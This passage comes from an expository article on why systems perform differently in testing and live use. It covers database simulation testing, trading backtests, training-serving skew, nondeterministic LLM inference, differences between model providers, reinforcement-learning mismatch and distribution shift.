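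A similar mismatch hid two of the crashes. Kingsbury flipped single bits in the database's files, while the VOPR corrupted whole sectors, which are much larger. A corrupted sector fails its checksum (a number calculated from the data to reveal damage), and the database repairs it from another machine. But the checksums left out some bytes, such as unused padding at the end of a record. If the only change was to a bit in those bytes, the checksum still passed, and a later safety check shut the database down. The VOPR missed the bug because its simulated damage was more severe than the real kind. The developers had to add smaller errors to reproduce it.

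Three other server crashes happened during upgrades. TigerBeetle tested single versions thoroughly but had no fuzz tests for upgrades between them. In one case, an operator installed version C while a machine was still switching from A to B. The machine started running B, found C on its disk and crashed, although the mismatch was harmless.

A test that checks only correctness would miss the delays, because the database still gave correct answers. In one test with five machines, killing one machine raised the minimum response time from under a millisecond to ten seconds. Under heavier load on a cluster of three, requests took roughly a hundred seconds until Kingsbury restarted the missing machine. The main machine sent each update around a ring, so one dead machine could hold up those after it. Kingsbury reports that TigerBeetle later added performance tests to its simulator and used them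 to reduce the delays.

The two remaining crashes were in the client software that customers' programs use to reach the database. In one, closing a client at the wrong moment made it read memory it had never filled in, which crashed the customer's whole program. In the other, TigerBeetle had deliberately made the client shut down the customer's program if the database refused its connection, for example because too many others were open.

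TigerBeetle's *A Descent Into the Vörtex* (2025) confirms that the VOPR replaced the real network and storage code and did not cover the wrapper and language-specific code around the shared client library. TigerBeetle built a second test system, Vortex, to cover these parts by running the released program through real clients. Vortex found two bugs in its first four months, one of them in the client wrapper. Tests on real systems also exposed operating system faults. *November in TigerLand* describes a test of 100 billion transfers in which some reads from the XFS file system returned a "try again" error that the developers had not expected.

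These tests complement simulation but can't replace it, because they cannot speed up time or repeat a failure exactly. Kingsbury credits much of the database's robustness to TigerBeetle's extensive testing, including simulation. In the later versions he found no violation of its central guarantee about the order of transactions, which is a very good result for a database under that much deliberate damage. Running the same code in test and live use did not prevent the remaining bugs, which came from data, faults and measurements that the tests had left out, or from code outside the simulator.

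### Code that already works live can fail somewhere else live

Even years of live use are only evidence that a program works under the conditions it has already run in. *Getting from tested to battle-tested* gives an example from Aria, the message system of the trading firm Jane Street. One Aria service sends recent data to other programs. It had run for a long time before the team extended it to programs in other regions.

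One night, a test produced a crash after a program requested data starting at byte 313,425 from a service that had restarted from a saved copy beginning at byte 315,567. The service should have returned an error, but it sent a block of zeros as though they were real data. The fault had been in the code for some time, but local programs never triggered it because they had advance information about which servers lacked the data they needed. Programs in other regions didn't have that information, so they sent requests without checking. Nobody thought to write a new test because the team was reusing existing code.

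The test ran on Antithesis, a commercial tool that controls execution at a lower level than FoundationDB or TigerBeetle do. It runs an entire system, with its ordinary network and file software, inside a virtual machine where every step is repeatable. The test therefore runs more of the real program, but the number of possible situations becomes enormous. Jane Street is leading a funding round for Antithesis, so it has a financial interest in the tool it praises, but the account of the bug is detailed enough to judge on its own.

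### Trading: one program, two clocks

Trading platforms often let customers run the same program on old prices and in the live market. QuantConnect does this, and it also runs a backtest alongside every live deployment, covering the same dates. Because the program and dates are the same, neither a lucky choice of strategy nor a change in the market can explain a difference between the two results. Unlike the Quantopian study, this comparison also includes real orders.

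QuantConnect's *Reconciliation* nevertheless warns that programs usually perform differently in live use than in tests, and lists many reasons. One of the simplest reasons involves a program that receives a price bar every minute, summarising that minute's trading, and checks the price at 10:00.

In the backtest, each bar arrives exactly when its minute ends, so the program already has the bar for 9:59 to 10:00 when the 10:00 check runs. In live trading, the check also runs at exactly 10:00, but that bar may arrive a hundredth of a second later. The program's newest bar during the check is then the one for 9:58 to 9:59.

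Suppose the older bar closes at $100.00 and the newer one at $100.40, and the program buys if the price is above $100.20. It buys in the backtest and does nothing live. If the stock ends the day at $103.00, the backtest records a profit of about $2.60 a share that the live account didn't make. The two accounts also have different holdings from then on, so a rule that depends on current holdings may continue to produce different decisions even when the prices are identical.

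The developer could make the program wait for the new bar before deciding, or delay the bars in the backtest as much as they are delayed live. With the second change, the two modes would agree, but both would use a price that is a minute old.

Other timing differences can be larger. If a program schedules three eight-minute jobs for 2:00, 3:00 and 4:00 in the morning, they run separately in live trading. In a backtest that uses only daytime prices, no data arrive until 9:31, so all three run then. Together they need 24 minutes, so the backtest reaches its ten-minute limit and stops. A program that acts only if the time is exactly 9:30:15 may work in a backtest, where data arrive at round times, but it will fail live because real data carry timestamps precise to the microsecond.

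The data a program has stored can also differ between test and live use. For example, a stock might trade at $100 for four days and then split, so that each share becomes two worth $50. The backtest adjusts the old prices to $50 by default, so the five-day average is $50. A live program that has been running all week has stored four prices of $100 and one of $50, which average $90, so it may treat the split as a crash. QuantConnect advises resetting such averages after a split and rebuilding them from past data. A program that loses its stored data when restarted can make similar errors.

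The same code may receive different data in a backtest than it did in live use. QuantConnect corrects errors in its price records as users report them, so a later backtest may use a corrected price where the live program acted on the wrong one. Some outside datasets timestamp figures at midnight, days before anyone could have obtained them, so a backtest on those datasets gives the program information from the future.

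The market also responds to orders differently in a backtest than in live trading. In a QuantConnect backtest, an order fills at once, and a limit order, which sets the worst price the trader will accept, fills as soon as the market touches that price. A live order takes about half a second to fill, and a limit order may wait behind others and never fill. By default, the backtest also leaves out the effect of a large order on the price. The recorded market is open-loop in this respect, because the old prices stay the same whatever the program buys.

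QuantConnect gives no figures for how much each cause matters, which must depend on the strategy. A delay of ten milliseconds should hardly affect a program that trades a few popular shares once a month. A program that trades large amounts every few seconds could lose its whole advantage if its orders are filled more slowly and at worse prices.

### Machine learning: the same calculation on different data

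Engineers call the machine-learning version of this problem training–serving skew. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* defines it as a difference between a model's performance in training and in service, and gives three causes. The first is that the two pipelines can handle data differently, which sharing code deals with. The other two are that the data can change between training and service, and that the model's own outputs can affect the data it later receives.

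Google recommends reusing code between training and live service wherever possible, and using the same programming language for both, because different languages make sharing code nearly impossible. It acknowledges that sharing all the code is difficult, because training processes millions of records together, while a live service has to look up the data for each request as it arrives. Google suggests letting each pipeline gather its own data into a common, readable form, which one shared function then converts into the model's input. The conversion is then the same in both pipelines, but the gathering steps can still differ.

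The same code can give different results in test and live use if it depends on stored values. For example, a common step subtracts a feature's average from its value and divides the result by the standard deviation. If the training average is 10 and the standard deviation is 4, a value of 12 becomes 0.5. If the live service recalculates the average from recent data and gets 12, the same function turns that value into 0. Hopsworks' *Consistent Transformations* therefore recommends saving such numbers with the model, along with the code.

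A company can detect a difference in code by comparing the features calculated by the training and live versions. Almeida recommends recording the features used for every live prediction, recalculating them with the training code for the same customers, and plotting the share that match each day. A 15-day count in place of a 30-day one would show up immediately. Companies can do this before release by running a model in shadow mode, where it receives live requests but nobody acts on its outputs. Hopsworks, which sells software for managing features, argues that comparing the distributions of training and live data cannot reveal a difference in code. That is true of the raw data, which may be identical even when the calculated features differ.

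Data that change over time are harder to deal with, because identical lookup code can return different values in training and in live use. Suppose a website trains a model to predict whether people will click on an article, and one feature is the number of comments. A reader saw the article on Monday, when it had five. If the training program looks up the number on Friday and finds 80, the model learns from a figure that nobody could have known on Monday.

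DoorDash measured how much such differences can matter for a model that ranks restaurant advertisements. *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models* (Song, Miao and Kumar, 2024) describes a new version with more than 40 added features. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks, was 2.1% better than the production model's baseline in tests on old data, but 1.8% worse in shadow mode on live requests.

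To find the cause, they rebuilt the new features for the live requests with the method used for training. The model's advantage returned, at 2.05%. These were the same requests on which it had just done badly, so the feature values must have caused the fall, and a change in customers' behaviour could not have.

The training data was built as if yesterday's values would be available, but most of the values the live service used were two or three days old. The live store also kept supplying a customer's last value for a feature after the customer no longer had one. The team estimated that these leftover values made up 45.6% of what the service fetched for one important feature. Sharing the formula for each feature between training and live use would not have fixed either fault, because the formulas did not cause them.

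Song and colleagues reduced the gap between test and live AUC from 4.3% to 0.76% by building the training and test data with a longer delay, closer to the real one. Part of that reduction came from a lower test score, because the test now used older features. The longer delay did not fix the leftover values. The team also suspects that the company's move from decision trees to neural networks made the problem worse. A tree treats a range of values the same, so a slightly wrong number often doesn't affect its output, whereas any change in the number can affect a neural network's output.

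Data tools can apply a delay like this automatically. Microsoft's *Offline feature retrieval using a point-in-time join* describes a lookup that, for an event at time *t* and a known delay *d*, uses only values dated *t* − *d* or earlier. With a three-day delay, an advertisement shown at noon on Friday gets the latest value dated noon on Tuesday or earlier. This works well if the delay is steady, but Song and colleagues found that the delay varied from feature to feature.

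Google prefers to have the live service save the exact feature values it uses, so that engineers can train the next model on them. The training data then include all the delays and leftovers that will affect the live model's inputs. When YouTube made this change, its home page improved significantly and the code became simpler. A new feature, however, has no saved history, so engineers must either wait for the service to collect some or start with reconstructed values and accept some error.

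Sometimes a feature is missing from the live service. At Pinterest, new models for predicting whether an advertisement would lead to a purchase reduced one measure of prediction error by 20–45% in tests, but in live experiments results did not improve or got worse. daily.dev's *Bridging the gap* reports that important features were in the training logs but not in the live data. sysdesign-wiki's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) adds a second cause, a mismatch between model versions. One network turned the user's request into a list of numbers, another did the same for each advertisement, and the system matched them by comparing the lists. If the two lists come from different versions of the model, their numbers may not be comparable, even if the surrounding code is the same.

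A live server may also run a trained model on different hardware or with different software libraries, which can change the model's outputs even when the inputs are identical.

### Agreement can hide a shared mistake

If Nubank's engineers had used the same code in training and live service, but that code had counted purchases over 15 days instead of 30, Almeida's daily plots would have shown 100% agreement on the wrong number. A learned model might have lost little accuracy, because it would have adjusted to the 15-day count during training. But a fixed rule that blocks customers after a certain number of purchases in 30 days would have been wrong in both testing and live use.

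The same danger applies to the simulator, since the people who write the program often write its simulated surroundings too. If they wrongly believe that a disk always keeps data it has reported as saved, the program will rely on that belief and the simulated disk will behave that way. The operating-system bugs in FoundationDB came from similar misunderstandings, and the simulation could not have exposed them, however long it ran, until someone corrected it.

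A good way to find such mistakes is to keep a second implementation, which shared code was meant to eliminate, and use it only as a check. Kingsbury's model of TigerBeetle was a check of this kind. It never served a customer, so any disagreement with the database did no harm and pointed to an error in one or the other. But a check is only as independent as its sources. Kingsbury worked from the documentation, so the model would have missed a mistake that appeared in both the documentation and the database. Outside records reduce that risk. A trading firm can compare its calculated fees with the broker's statement, and a bank can compare its purchase counts with what customers see on their own accounts.

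Shared code still makes the remaining differences easier to trace. If a company saves its live inputs, with their arrival times and the program's stored state, it can replay them in test mode. If the replay reproduces the live output, the code behaves the same way in both modes, and the original test must have used different conditions. If it doesn't, either something is missing from the record or the program runs differently on the live machines.

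| Cause of the difference | Effect of sharing code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one calculation | Removed | A 30-day count in training and a 15-day count live |
| Corrections made to only one version | Removed | A fix that never reaches the live service |
| Delays, crashes and lost messages | Reduced, if the simulator includes realistic ones | The price bar that arrives after 10:00 |
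| Different stored state | Reduced, if both modes load the same saved state | An average that still contains prices from before a split |
| Inputs that the test never generates | Untouched | TigerBeetle's two-field queries |
| Old, missing or later corrected data | Untouched | DoorDash's leftover feature values |
| Reactions of other people | Untouched | A large order that moves the price |
| Code outside the shared part | Untouched | TigerBeetle's client software |
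| Qualities that the test does not measure | Untouched | Slow responses after a machine fails |
| A mistaken assumption in the shared code | Untouched, and harder to notice | A 15-day count in both modes |

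## Why can the same trained model give different outputs in live service?

A test and a live service can run the same code, receive the same prompt and load the same weights (the numbers a model learned in training), and still produce different text. Some of these differences start as rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is, and they mostly average out over many runs. Others come from the company's settings for the service, such as a limit on reply length. These can change the average score, and repeating the test will not remove them.

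### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model calculates a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token's probability is 62% at a temperature of 2, 73% at 1 and 88% at 0.5, and it approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero. The software then samples, drawing one token at random with these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Many developers also set a top-p limit, which restricts the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%.

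At a temperature of zero, the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding. Even then, the same prompt can give different text. The two coding runs, for example, produced 93 identical tokens before they differed.

### Why the arithmetic depends on other users

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Many services use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two or three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16 the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of that step, so adding 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding. Starting from 1 and adding the small numbers separately gives 1, because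 each is less than half of the step and the sum rounds back to 1 each time.

A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it produces. The usual explanation for why the order of addition varies, given by Yuan and colleagues, is that the many processors on a graphics chip (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects this explanation for ordinary text generation. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time, even though many processors share the work.

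The order of addition changes because servers handle requests in batches. When a batch is large, each processor can add up a whole list by itself. When it is small, some processors would have nothing to do, so the software splits each list among several of them and then adds the partial sums. A customer's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, even though none of their text enters the customer's request. The server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same requests in the same batches, but customers can't arrange that.

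*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) supports this account. Its calculations were repeatable when one GPU handled one request at a time in a single number format. The outputs differed when the format changed from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format that keeps more digits but covers a smaller range.

### How one token changes the rest

A rounding error matters only if it changes which token ranks first. Yuan and colleagues show the point where two runs of the same prompt diverge. In one run, "know" led "have" in probability by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The lead of "know" in score shrank from 0.125 to almost zero. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could account for the change.

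After that, the two runs are working on different text, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Even a small chance of a flip adds up over a long reply. If each token has a 0.1% chance of flipping, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one flip in 1,000 tokens is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

The chance of at least one flip is about 10% for 100 tokens and above 99.9% for 10,000. Models that write out long reasoning before answering are therefore more likely to be affected than those that answer in a sentence. Real flips are not independent or evenly spread, because they occur where two tokens have nearly the same probability.

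A 2025 experiment by Thinking Machines shows both effects. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so different wording need not mean a difference in quality.

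Thinking Machines then replaced the parts of the software that add up lists with "batch-invariant" versions, which always add in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and an improved one took 42.

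### How far benchmark scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated this in BF16, FP16 and FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors.

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the scores of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, over 90% of its answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its scores on this larger set varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.04 points in BF16.

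The standard deviation of 9.15 points is less alarming given that the test has only 30 problems. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation is less than three problems. The percentage of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Greedy decoding in BF16 was therefore about as variable as a single run with random sampling could be, and a single score on 30 problems is weak evidence with either method.

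When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling and averaged many runs, the spread between set-ups shrank. For the same model in BF16, the spread was 1.7 points with 16 runs of each problem and 0.4 with 64. These changes behave like extra random draws, so a tester can deal with them by running the test more often.

FP32 would remove most of the variation, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues also tested a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed.

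The choice of inference engine, the program that runs a trained model to produce text, can also change the output. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared five engines with a reference program. On a set of hard science questions, one small model's text diverged from the reference program's as early as the 12th token. Besides rounding numbers, an engine also prepares the prompt and interprets the reply, and mistakes in those steps can do far more damage than rounding differences.

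### The same weights in a different service

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 model, so anyone can run it. The company tests a service by sending it about 4,000 requests and counting the valid tool calls, the structured instructions a model uses to operate other software. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that the same model produced only 218 when run on vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models.

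Most of the failures came from the prompt template, which turns a conversation into the text that the model continues. That text should have ended with a marker showing that the assistant speaks next. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only the settings it explicitly declares, and Kimi's template did not declare the one that adds the marker. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text. The template also mishandled empty messages, which vLLM had converted into lists, and printed programming code into the prompt.

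A third fault involved the labels on tool calls. If a conversation contained old calls labeled in another system's format, the model sometimes copied that format, and vLLM then rejected otherwise valid calls. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by renaming the old labels before the model receives them.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000, but more than 300 others still failed. Some of these called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available for the current request. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents such calls, which vLLM lacked. A developer who tests Kimi through Moonshot's service and then runs the same weights independently is therefore using a different system from the one they tested.

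Outsiders often can't see these additions. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare chatbots. Its open models at first ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), while commercial ones usually had one, which may have put the open models at a disadvantage. The site's operators cannot tell whether a commercial service also edits requests, passes them between models or uses tools. Some providers may also quantize an open model (store its weights with fewer bits to save memory) without saying so.

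*API-TAIL* (2026) looked for such differences in two open models that many companies offer. It could classify 36 endpoints (the addresses through which a provider serves a model). Ten of them served weights of about four bits, added their own system prompt or ignored the temperature the customer requested. The other 26 still differed in undocumented ways. Earlier work by the same researchers found that even one model's developer, in its own service, applies a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens that have already appeared, which makes repetition less likely.

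Customers have limited means of checking whether a service runs the model as published. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tested nine companies offering Llama models by comparing their services' replies with text generated from the published weights. But when *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried this test on smaller models with quantized weights, it detected the quantization less than 20% of the time.

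*API-TAIL* uses a copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each reply is. It adjusts for differences that affect all replies, such as temperature, then counts the replies that are still very surprising. In most cases, 200 requests gave it a good chance of detecting when a different model had answered one in ten of them. It had almost no chance in one realistic case, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. A company that relies on an outside provider could therefore miss a partial change of model between its tests and live use.

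### Three faults in Claude's service

Problems like these also affect companies that serve their own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three infrastructure faults lowered the quality of Claude's replies for some users in August and September 2025. The company serves Claude on three kinds of hardware and aims for the same quality on all of them.

The earliest fault, which began on August 5, sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts, and the replies were worse. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread requests among servers made this more common, and in the worst hour 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users had a run of bad replies while others noticed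 nothing. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

On August 25, a wrong setting on one type of chip, Google's TPU, began causing the model to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who wrote in English received replies with Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious errors.

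The remaining fault began with a rounding problem. Anthropic's engineers had known since 2024 that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they had added a workaround. The software did some calculations in 16 bits and others in 32, which could give different results for which token was most likely. In late August 2025 the engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

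Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and it gives several reasons why these missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark answers could still be right. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

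Averages also reveal rare faults poorly. Suppose Claude completes 80% of tasks, and every misrouted request fails. A misrouting rate of 0.8% would lower the average to 79.4%. Detecting that fall about 80% of the time would take about 62,500 test conversations before the change and the same number after it, by the formula for comparing two systems in the section on chance. No test of any size would find the fault if its requests did not go through the faulty routing. Anthropic has since begun to build more sensitive tests and to run evaluations continuously on its live systems. It has also added a check for unexpected characters, which can detect the fault that produces them from a single reply.

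### Comparing providers

Several groups now run the same test on a given open model through every company that offers it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences between providers for every model tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. By contrast, when the prompt and temperature were changed for one model, its average score ranged only from 74% to 80%, a difference that could have been chance.

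Most of the causes were mundane. Some providers returned empty or incomplete replies, or stopped at a lower limit than they advertised. Others refused requests because of heavy traffic, and Epoch AI counted these refusals as wrong answers. One provider did not receive the setting for how much a model should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all scored the same. Newer models, which people most want to test, had more of these problems than established ones.

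*Token Arena* (2026) found that AIME 2025 scores differed by up to 9.5 points across 19 endpoints serving OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, and that scores on a broader measure of quality differed by up to 4.8 points. Even if all 19 endpoints were equally good, their highest and lowest scores would differ by about 3.7 standard errors on average. A standard error of 2.6 points would be enough to produce the 9.5-point range by chance, so the range alone cannot show which providers are worse.

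The research company Artificial Analysis deals with this better. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes tests of tool use, hard reasoning and recall from long documents. The company runs each test three or ten times on every endpoint and compares the results with its own installation of the model. It calls an endpoint worse only if the confidence interval lies wholly below the reference. In results published in August 2026, most endpoints matched the reference. The lowest-scoring ones produced roughly half as many tokens, because of limits on output or reduced reasoning.

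Moonshot also found that differences between providers were common. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the low scores users reported to the wrong temperature or top-p setting. The company's tests now check these settings first. They also include problems that need very long answers, because short answers can hide the effects of quantization and of faults in the model's working memory.

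Accuracy varies between providers of the same model, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that they also differ in speed and in how much text they accept at once. A support agent tested on short conversations could score the same on two services, then fail on one when a long complaint exceeds its limit.

### When the trainer and the live engine disagree

Differences between engines can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in good answers more likely. For speed, developers usually generate the answers with an inference engine and update the weights with a separate program, the trainer. Both load the same weights but do the arithmetic differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

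*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect by training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics twice, once with vLLM and once with VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. With vLLM, the average reward on training problems reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255, while with VeXact it kept rising, to 0.753. VeXact also did better in experiments on a smaller model with three random seeds, so the collapse was probably not due to chance. However, nearly all the tests used mathematics.

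The disagreement did far more damage than its average size would suggest. In one experiment with the smaller model, the trainer and the inference engine usually gave almost the same probability, but for a few tokens one gave nearly three times the other's. Training could then improve the model as the trainer calculated it without improving the text that the inference engine produced. Early in another run, 17.3% of the measured changes in token probability went in the wrong direction for the engine, compared with none when VeXact was used.

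A common correction is importance sampling. If the engine gave a token a probability *q* and the trainer gives it *p*, the trainer multiplies that token's effect on the weights by *p*/*q*. For example, a token with *q* = 0.10 and *p* = 0.08 has 0.8 of its normal effect. Developers usually cap the ratio, often at 2, so that a single rare token cannot dominate. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this method corrects the probability of each token given the text before it, but not the probability that the engine would have written that earlier text.

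Large training systems have another source of mismatch, because the engine may go on writing with old weights while the trainer updates its own. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. If *p*old is the probability that the trainer would calculate from the engine's older weights, then:

log *p* − log *q* = (log *p* − log *p*old) + (log *p*old − log *q*)

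The first bracketed term comes from the old weights and grows as training continues, while the second comes from the arithmetic and stays roughly constant. In one experiment, a small model trained on number puzzles for 40 steps, either with an engine that used 8-bit numbers or with one that kept its original weights throughout. With a well-matched engine, the model solved 46.5% of test puzzles.

| Correction | 8-bit engine | Engine with old weights |
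|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering subtracts a part of each update that would be zero if the two programs agreed. It was enough to correct for low precision but did badly with old weights, where even the combination recovered only part of the loss. The researchers' own method, which also refreshes the engine's weights when they fall too far behind, scored 31.7% with old weights, no better than the combination. A developer therefore needs to know which mismatch is present before choosing a correction. The training runs were very short, so the percentages may not carry over to large ones.

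Other fixes are meant to remove the mismatch at its source. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several, including using FP16 in both programs and making their calculations match exactly. In models that send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts, a small rounding error can change which experts are used. For these models, the trainer can reuse the engine's choices. When Thinking Machines trained a model without any correction, the reward collapsed. Either importance sampling or making the two programs match exactly prevented the collapse.

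### What averages out, and what exact repetition is worth

Repeating a test reduces the random error in the measured gap between test and live performance, but it doesn't reduce any real difference between them. If a live service cuts off long replies and this lowers an agent's true success rate from 80% to 76%, the four-point gap remains until someone changes the length limit.

Rounding that varies with the batch mostly adds random error. Prompt templates, output limits and misrouting can change the true average. Quantization is also a kind of rounding, but it can change the true average too because it alters the weights in the same way for every request.

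Averaging results over many requests helps testers more than it helps individual customers. If a model is almost evenly split between approving and refusing a refund, the company's overall approval rate may stay steady while whether a particular customer gets one depends on how busy the server was.

Exact repetition is most useful for finding faults. An engineer can rerun a failed conversation and get the same failure, which is also the main attraction of the database simulators. It also allows a very sensitive test of updates to the serving software that should not change the output. A single different token reveals a problem, whereas a benchmark might need thousands of conversations to do so. However, Thinking Machines notes that a different GPU or software version may still give different results.

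A repeatable answer can still be wrong, and repeating a test exactly does not make its score a better estimate of live performance. In one of Yuan and colleagues' FP32 experiments, the average score was identical in every set-up even with random sampling, which suggests that each set-up used the same random draws. Different draws could have produced a higher or lower score, and customers who word their requests differently will also get different answers.

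## What happens when live use takes a model outside its test conditions?

A company can deploy the same model it tested and still get a different score, because customers' requests differ from those in the test set. This difference is called distribution shift. Some kinds of request may be more or less common in live use than in the test, or may not have been in the test at all.

### A changed mix of inputs

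Suppose the inputs fall into types, and type *k* makes up a share *qₖ* of live use. If the system succeeds on that type with probability *sₖ*, then:

live score = Σₖ *qₖ* × *sₖ*

The test score is the same sum with the test's shares *pₖ*, so the change in mix adds Σₖ (*qₖ* − *pₖ*) × *sₖ* to the gap. In the invented example below, two support agents handle routine questions and refund disputes. Routine questions make up 80% of the test but 50% of live requests.

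| Agent (invented) | Routine questions | Refund disputes | Test score | Live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 95% | 60% | 88% | 77.5% |
| E | 85% | 80% | 84% | 82.5% |

D's score falls by 10.5 points and D loses its lead over E because disputes are more common in live use, although neither agent has become worse at handling any type of case. A change in the mix of cases can therefore reverse a ranking as well as lower a success rate.

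A developer who knows the live shares, perhaps from the logs of an older product, can put them into the formula before release. This makes the score less precise. If the test had 80 routine questions and 20 disputes, reweighting raises the standard error of D's score from 2.9 points to 5.6, because half of the result now depends on 20 conversations. Reweighting is also accurate only if D handles live disputes as well as it handled the ones in the test. If live disputes more often involve a lost receipt, the developer has to split disputes into two types, which leaves even fewer test conversations for each.

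A driving model's overall pass rate can depend on the mix of scenes it drives in. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well driving models turn at junctions in simulated scenes built from recordings of real streets. One of their own models passed 69% of its attempts in scenes from the Waymo recordings and 45% in scenes from another collection, KITTI-360. At those rates, it would pass 57% of attempts if they were split equally between the two collections, and 47% if nine in ten were in KITTI-360 scenes. The tested turns come from only 22 places, so both measured rates could change with a larger sample.

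### Inputs of a new kind

If live use includes a type of input that the test left out, the developer has no success rate for that type to put into the formula and can only calculate a range for the live score. Suppose agent D succeeds on 88% of familiar requests, and 10% of live requests are of a new type. Its live score is then between 79.2%, if it fails every new request, and 89.2%, if it handles them all. The developer can narrow this range only by testing the agent on the new type of request.

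A model can fail almost completely outside its test conditions. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which researchers at Toyota ran a published model that detects vehicles from several cameras on a car with a different arrangement of five cameras. Its mean average precision was 0.041, on a scale where 1 would mean finding every vehicle without false alarms. The model had the correct position and angle of each new camera, but it still depended on the old arrangement in ways that this information did not correct.

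One such dependence was on camera height, which changes how far below the horizon a given point on the road appears. Another was on the time between updates. Some detectors estimate speed by dividing how far a vehicle seems to have moved by that time. If the detector misplaces a parked car by 10 cm between two updates half a second apart, the car appears to move at 0.2 m/s. With updates every tenth of a second, the same error makes the car appear to move at 1 m/s. Zhu and colleagues corrected dependences like these without retraining the detector, and its score on the five cameras rose to 0.420.

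### Equal test scores, different models

Chance affects training as well as use. A random seed typically sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the training data, so two runs of the same program on the same data with different seeds produce different models. Developers usually treat those models as interchangeable if their test scores match.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that models can do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as their training data but behave differently on other data. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many such models. For example, if every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, one model may recognise cows by their shape and another partly by the grass. Testing the models on more photographs from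 the same set cannot reveal this difference, but testing them on a photograph of a cow on a beach might.

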